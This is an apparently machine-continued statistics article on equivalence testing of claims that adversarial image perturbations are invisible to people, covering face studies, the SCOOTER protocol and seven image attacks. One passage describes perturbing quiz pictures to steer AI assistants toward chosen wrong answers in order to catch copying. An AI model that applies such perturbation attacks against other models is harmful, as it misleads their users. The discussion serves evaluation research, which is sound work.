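Xu and colleagues call the accuracy at 4/255 in their face study "statistically identical" to chance, which they took to be one third. Volunteers gave 273 correct answers out of 780, or 35%. If the true accuracy were one third, about 32% of such studies would have results at least this far from it (p ≈ 0.32). The result is therefore compatible with one third, but also with the other values in the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 32% to 38%.

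A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data don't rule out chance. If the true accuracy had been 36%, a study of this size would have missed the difference about two times in three. This reasoning also assumes that chance accuracy is one third, which is doubtful when "same" is one of the answers.

### Small studies find no difference

Treating a non-significant result as proof of invisibility rewards researchers for collecting less data. Compusense's *Best practices in sensory equivalence testing* shows this with simulated tasting tests in which tasters had to find the odd sample out of three, and one taster in ten could really tell the two products apart. With that same underlying difference, researchers who took a non-significant result as proof of similarity would have declared the products similar 60% of the time with 54 answers, but only 3% of the time with 540.

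People can also perform above chance on differences that seem impossible to detect. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, briefly showed students two clouds of dots and asked which had more. The hardest comparison was 51 dots against 50, and people in pilot tests had no confidence in their answers to it. The 410 students in the analysis did 56 of these trials each and were right 51.3% of the time, reliably above 50%. With only 20 students, the same advantage would have been non-significant more than four times in five.

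Sanford and Halberda also compared two accounts of how accuracy changes as the clouds become more alike. In one, it falls smoothly and reaches 50% only when the clouds are equal. In the other, people give up and guess once the difference falls below some limit. The smooth account fitted better for 398 of the 410 students. If image noise works the same way, any change that affects the sensation at all will raise accuracy a little, and a study can show that accuracy is below a stated figure but cannot prove that it is exactly 50%.

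In one of their own results, about half the students saw the two clouds side by side, for one second in total, and scored 50.5% when comparing 51 items with 50, which was not significantly above chance. With 202 people, the 95% interval runs only from about 49.7% to 51.3%. The narrow interval, rather than the lack of significance, is good evidence that average accuracy in that display was below 52%.

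### Answers from the same people

The interval of 32% to 38% for the face study treats the 780 answers as independent, but 26 people gave 30 answers each. Two answers from one person tend to be more alike than two answers from different people. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person and m is the number of answers per person, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

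1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The 780 answers then carry about as much information as 318 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 30% to 40%.

The spread of scores implies a correlation of about 0.04 at 8/255 and a lower one at 4/255, but 26 people are too few to measure it well. Everyone judged the same 30 pairs of photographs, so differences between the pairs would add further uncertainty.

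### Choosing a margin first

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest acceptable visibility, and then assumes that the perturbation is at least that visible unless the data rule it out. A study with too little data cannot rule it out, so a small sample can no longer lead the researcher to conclude that the perturbation is invisible.

Christensen describes the calculation for forced-choice tasks and calls it a similarity test. Its p-value is the probability of getting no more correct answers than the study did if the true accuracy were exactly at the margin. A one-sided test at the 5% level passes when the upper end of a 90% confidence interval lies below the margin.

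Suppose a researcher wants to rule out an accuracy of 55% in 2AFC. Under Case V, 55% corresponds to a d′ of 0.18, or about a fifth of a JND. The *power* of the study is the probability that it will pass if nobody sees anything and the true accuracy is 50%. For 90% power, the number of independent trials is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

Here 1.645 is the Z-score of 95%, which comes from the test's 5% level, and 1.282 is the Z-score of 90%, which comes from the power. A single guess has a variance of 0.25, and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to the margin.

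With 860 trials, the study passes if observers give 448 correct answers or fewer (52.1%). A score of 53% would fail, because a true accuracy of 55% would still produce a score that low more than one time in ten. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the margin gets stricter.

| Accuracy to rule out | d′ at the margin | Independent trials for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 210 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 860 |
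| 52% | 0.07 | 5,350 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 21,400 |

These numbers apply when the true accuracy is exactly 50%. If it were 52%, a study with 860 trials would pass only about half the time, and reaching 90% power would take about 2,360 trials.

Observers who consistently pick the wrong image can see a difference too, so a careful study would also rule out accuracies below 45%. Statisticians call this pair of tests *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. A study needs about 1,080 trials to pass both with 90% power.

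The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone whose interval ends at 58% could set the margin at 60% and conclude that the perturbation is invisible.

An equivalence test on overall accuracy would not have supported the claim about 4/255, because when "same" is an allowed answer, accuracy also falls if participants are reluctant to report a difference. The equivalence margin would have to be set in d′.

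### A real difference inside the margin

A result can differ reliably from zero and still pass an equivalence test. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. They perturbed the pictures in multiple-choice questions, with a noise budget of 16/255, to steer AI assistants towards wrong answers chosen in advance. A student who submits many of those wrong answers has probably copied from an assistant. The scheme is fair only if the noise doesn't make honest students more likely to choose those answers.

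Five researchers with teaching experience estimated how likely a student was to choose each answer. Each saw only one version of a question, clean or perturbed, and didn't know which wrong answer the noise was meant to promote. Braun and colleagues had set a margin of five percentage points in either direction. Estimates for the promoted wrong answer averaged 2.75 points higher with the perturbed picture, with a 90% interval from 1.58 to 3.92 points.

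The whole interval is above zero, so the perturbed questions got higher estimates. It is also entirely inside the margin, so the difference counts as acceptably small. An ordinary significance test would have shown only that there was a difference.

The estimates describe what teachers expect of students, since no students took part. Braun and colleagues calculated the interval from differences between questions, so it doesn't show how much five other assessors might have disagreed with these five. The five-point margin is also generous for an answer that few students would choose, since it would allow a 5% share to double.

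In a second check, three people each compared the clean and perturbed versions of all 300 pictures and judged whether both contained the same information for answering the question. Of the 900 judgements, 92.8% were "same", 5.2% "unsure" and 2.1% "different". Excluding the "unsure" judgements, 97.8% were "same" (95% interval 95.3% to 99.0%). This interval is about as wide as 300 independent judgements would give, which is reasonable because three people judged each picture.

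Neither check tested whether people could see the noise. Someone who notices heavy grain in a diagram can still read it, and should answer "same". In the face study, volunteers correctly picked the perturbed photograph in 88% of pairs at the same budget. The evidence from Braun and colleagues supports the claim that their perturbations preserve meaning, but the perturbations may well be plainly visible.

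### Observers who differ from the average

An average accuracy of 55% in 2AFC can come from a slight advantage that everyone shares, or from one observer in ten who always finds the perturbed image while the rest guess. The average alone therefore can't rule out that some people see the perturbation every time.

Such differences between people also affect the equivalence test. *Equivalence and non‐inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* (2023) points out that when each person makes repeated judgments, the standard binomial test remains valid for showing a difference but not for showing equivalence. This is because a difference test in 2AFC assumes that nobody can see the perturbation, so every answer is a 50/50 guess and people don't differ in ability. An equivalence test assumes that the perturbation is visible, and some people may then see it much better than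 others.

Suppose 29 people do 30 trials each, in a population where one person in ten always finds the perturbed image and the others guess. True accuracy is exactly at the 55% margin, so the test should pass the perturbation no more than 5% of the time. The binomial test would pass it about 19% of the time, because many samples of 29 include only one or two of the people who can see the perturbation, and some include none.

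*Equivalence and non‐inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* offers a replacement that allows for differences between people. It loses only a moderate amount of statistical power, as long as nobody repeats the task too many times. Testing more people with fewer trials each also helps, and with one trial per person the problem disappears.

Individual scores are a more direct safeguard. Someone who always sees the noise will get 30 out of 30, which a guesser would manage about once in a billion tries. Christensen considers it almost always unreasonable to divide people into those who always detect a difference and those who always guess. Partial ability is harder to spot, but a person who is right 80% of the time would typically score about 24 out of 30, and the chance that any of 29 guessers would score that high is only 2%.

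If nobody in a study can see a perturbation, no analysis of the results can show whether people outside the study can. If one person in ten can see it, a random sample of 26 will include no such person about 6% of the time. Even if a study proved that none of its 26 volunteers could see the perturbation, the share of the population who can might be as high as 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 volunteers, none of whom could see it.

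Opposite preferences can also cancel out among people who see a difference. When Mantiuk and colleagues had people rate sharpened photographs, one observer sometimes rated moderate sharpening above the original, while another rated most sharpened versions well below it. If a forced-choice study asked such people which image looked better, they could choose each image 50% of the time overall, even though they could all easily tell the images apart.

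### Images that differ from the average

The same applies to photographs. If everyone sees the noise in three photographs out of 30 and nobody sees it in the other 27, average accuracy is again 55%. Similarly, the 2.1% of "different" judgements about the exercise pictures amount to 19 answers. These could come from one judge marking each of 19 pictures "different", or from all three judges marking the same six pictures and one judge marking a seventh.

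Accuracy for each photograph would reveal the obvious cases, such as a photograph that all 29 observers get right. Showing that a particular photograph is below the 55% margin is much harder. It takes about 860 answers about that photograph, preferably from different people, and few studies could collect that many for every image. A more realistic aim is to estimate an upper limit on the share of obvious failures. If none of 30 randomly chosen photographs is visibly altered, up to about 10% of the photographs they came from still could be.

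### Equivalence testing with ratings

*SCOOTER* applies equivalence testing to adversarial images. It provides a study protocol with software, and reports experiments on seven attacks that have no fixed limit on pixel changes. Three of the attacks recolour photographs, and three use diffusion models, a kind of AI image generator. The seventh is designed to fool models that the attacker cannot inspect.

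Each participant rates 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real photographs, 50 were altered by the attack under study, and six are attention checks. An attack counts as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2 points. The analysis uses a mixed model, because each participant sees a different random selection of images, and then applies two one-sided tests (TOST) with margins of ±0.2.

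Participants first have to pass a colour-vision test with five images and pick the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. There are also six attention checks, three with heavily distorted pictures and three with pictures containing a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of the six is excluded. The attention checks removed only two to five people per attack, while the colour-vision test and practice pairs removed between 24 and 49.

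The practice pairs exclude some people who are bad at spotting alterations, which makes the study a stricter test of invisibility but less representative of ordinary viewers. The effect was probably small, since in one experiment, adding seven people who had got only four pairs right changed the average rating of altered images from −1.67 to −1.65.

In the 2024 prototype, *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues planned to invite 690 people per attack because nobody knew how large an effect to expect. They later ran three experiments with 61 to 74 people each and drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants from each experiment. The average ratings hardly varied between subsets, so they settled on 50 people per attack. The average rating for real images differed from its overall value by at most about 0.2, and they used this as the margin.

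This procedure makes the ratings look more stable than they are. Two subsets of 50 from the same 61 people share most of their members, so their averages will be similar. After correction for the overlap, the average for real images would have a standard error of about 0.06 in a fresh sample of 50, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 in the subsets. The equivalence margin is also based on how much averages fluctuate, when it should be based on how much visibility is acceptable.

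The 0.2-point margin is defensible. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3, so 0.2 points is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. If ratings behaved like the sensations in Thurstone's model, this would correspond to 54% or 55% in 2AFC. But the margin applies to averages, so it can hide visible failures. If everyone gave −2 to one altered image in 15 and rated the rest like real photographs, the averages would differ by just under 0.2 points, and a large enough study would conclude that the attack is invisible.

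None of the seven attacks came close to passing.

| Attack | Participants | Real images | Altered images | Gap | Share of attempts that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv (colour) | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 50 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
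| AdvPP (diffusion) | 50 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 50 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |
| GA-DMI-FSA (transfer) | 50 | 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.01 | 4% |

*SCOOTER* treats the failed equivalence tests as evidence that people can see the alterations. Failing to show equivalence doesn't prove a difference, or vice versa. But the gaps here are large enough to show that they can, since even the smallest is five times the margin.

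Ratings of real images also matter, because average ratings of altered images alone don't show how sure participants were that real photographs were real. Participants who judged AdvPP or ACA were less sure of this than those in the other four main experiments, and spent over eight seconds on each image rather than six or seven.

The attacked model was trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255, so attacks probably had to make larger changes than in the papers that introduced them. This may partly explain the conflict with those papers' claims of invisibility. *SCOOTER* finds no link between fooling the model and escaping human notice, but across the seven attacks in the table, those that succeeded more often tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of 0.82), though seven are too few to establish a general rule.

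The researchers also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images on the same scale. This costs at most about $5 per attack, compared with $293 for a human study. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to roughly nine in ten altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Such a cheap screen can reject an obvious attack, but it was least reliable for AdvPP, which people found hardest to spot.

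### Ratings or forced choice

*SCOOTER* favors ratings because they distinguish a participant who is mildly suspicious of an image from one who is certain. Fazlija and colleagues used a slider from −100 to +100 because, they argued, an attack that barely convinces people could otherwise get the same score as one that leaves no trace.

They compare ratings with labelling single images "modified" or "unmodified", where a strict criterion can hide weak suspicions. The comparison applies less to 2AFC, where even a faint impression can tip the choice. Averaging ratings also treats the steps of the scale as equal, so one "definitely modified" and one "unsure" count the same as two "probably modified".

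Mantiuk and colleagues compared forced choice with two rating methods, using ten photographs with different amounts of compression or sharpening. Forced choice separated similar versions best, with a reliably larger effect size (the difference between average scores, divided by their standard deviation) than either rating method. It was also faster. To compare two versions of a photograph, most observers could complete 170 measurements in half an hour by forced choice and 65 by rating single images. But only 11 people did the forced-choice experiment, and they judged quality, not whether an image had been altered.

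*SCOOTER* defines imperceptibility for an altered photograph shown by itself, so ratings of single images suit its definition. A perturbation could pass an equivalence test on those ratings and still fail one on 2AFC responses, where the equivalence margin is a percentage of correct answers.
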